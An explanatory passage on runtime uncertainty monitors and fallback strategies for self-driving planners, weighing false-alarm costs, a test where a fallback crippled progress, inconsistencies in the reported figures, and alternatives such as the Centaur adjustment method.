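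By these figures, the monitor flagged about 30% of all plans, and about a third of its alarms were correct. If a fallback always prevented the failure, acting on these alarms would be worthwhile as long as a failure is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary fallback. A collision easily meets that condition, but the comparison changes if the fallback is itself risky or stops the car every few seconds.

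The fallback in this test replaced the planned path with the most similar of 20 paths that score well on average. The driving score combines several parts:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

"No collision" refers to collisions that are the car's own fault. All the parts run from 0 to 100%.

| | Planner alone | With fallback after an alarm |
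|---|---|---|
| No collision | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| On the road | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2 |
| Driving score | 90.3 | 64.2 |

The fallback made driving safer, but the car hardly moved. Under this formula, a car that stood still safely would score 58, only about six points below the planner with its fallback.

The size of the loss is doubtful, however, because the published figures are inconsistent. If 15.6% of plans scored zero, the planner's average could not be above 84.4, yet Sima and colleagues report 90.3. And if the fallback replaced only 30% of plans, progress could not have fallen below about 56. Either the fallback replaced far more plans than the detection test implies, or the two tests used different settings. The results support the claim that an overcautious fallback can reduce progress a lot, but they don't show how much progress would be lost at this monitor's alarm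 rate.

The test also scored each plan separately, without letting the car drive on from where the plan would have taken it, so it doesn't show what would happen if the system switched repeatedly between the planner and the fallback. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020), in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern*, warn that corrective action after a false alarm can destabilize a system that would otherwise have remained safe and stable.

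Falling back only when an assertion and the uncertainty estimate both raise an alarm would reduce the number of needless fallbacks. Suppose engineers added an assertion that flagged 70% of failed plans and 10% of good ones, and that its mistakes were independent of the uncertainty estimate's. Requiring both alarms would increase the share of correct alarms from about 32% to 77%, but it would catch only 44% of failed plans.

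Milder responses make false alarms less harmful, so the system can tolerate more of them. The monitor that Duracz and colleagues describe can trigger the collection of more data before it triggers a change of course. Their example is a drone that has to avoid no-fly zones and estimates its position by comparing photographs with stored images. If confidence that it will stay clear of a zone is too low, the drone can switch on satellite positioning, which is more accurate, and a false alarm then uses only a little extra energy.

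Sima and colleagues propose adjusting the planner instead of overriding it. Their method, Centaur, slightly changes the planner's weights in the direction that would have reduced its uncertainty over the previous four images. This raised the driving score from 90.3 to 92.6 with almost no loss of progress. Human drivers score 94.8. A closely related version reached 91.8 when it adjusted the planner every time and 91.3 when it did so only after an alarm, so responding to alarms alone kept about two thirds of the gain. It also cut the average time per plan from 313 milliseconds to 280.

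Hand-written corrections did worse in the one comparison that Sima and colleagues include. Another planner, UniAD, can adjust its path to minimise expert-defined penalties for unsafe driving. The adjustment lowered its score from 83.4 to 75.2 and made it progress less, collide more often and leave the road more often.

Centaur's adjustment has little effect when the planner is already highly confident. In one scene that Sima and colleagues show, the method raised the scores of two better paths, but the planner's confidence in its original choice was too high for the choice to change.
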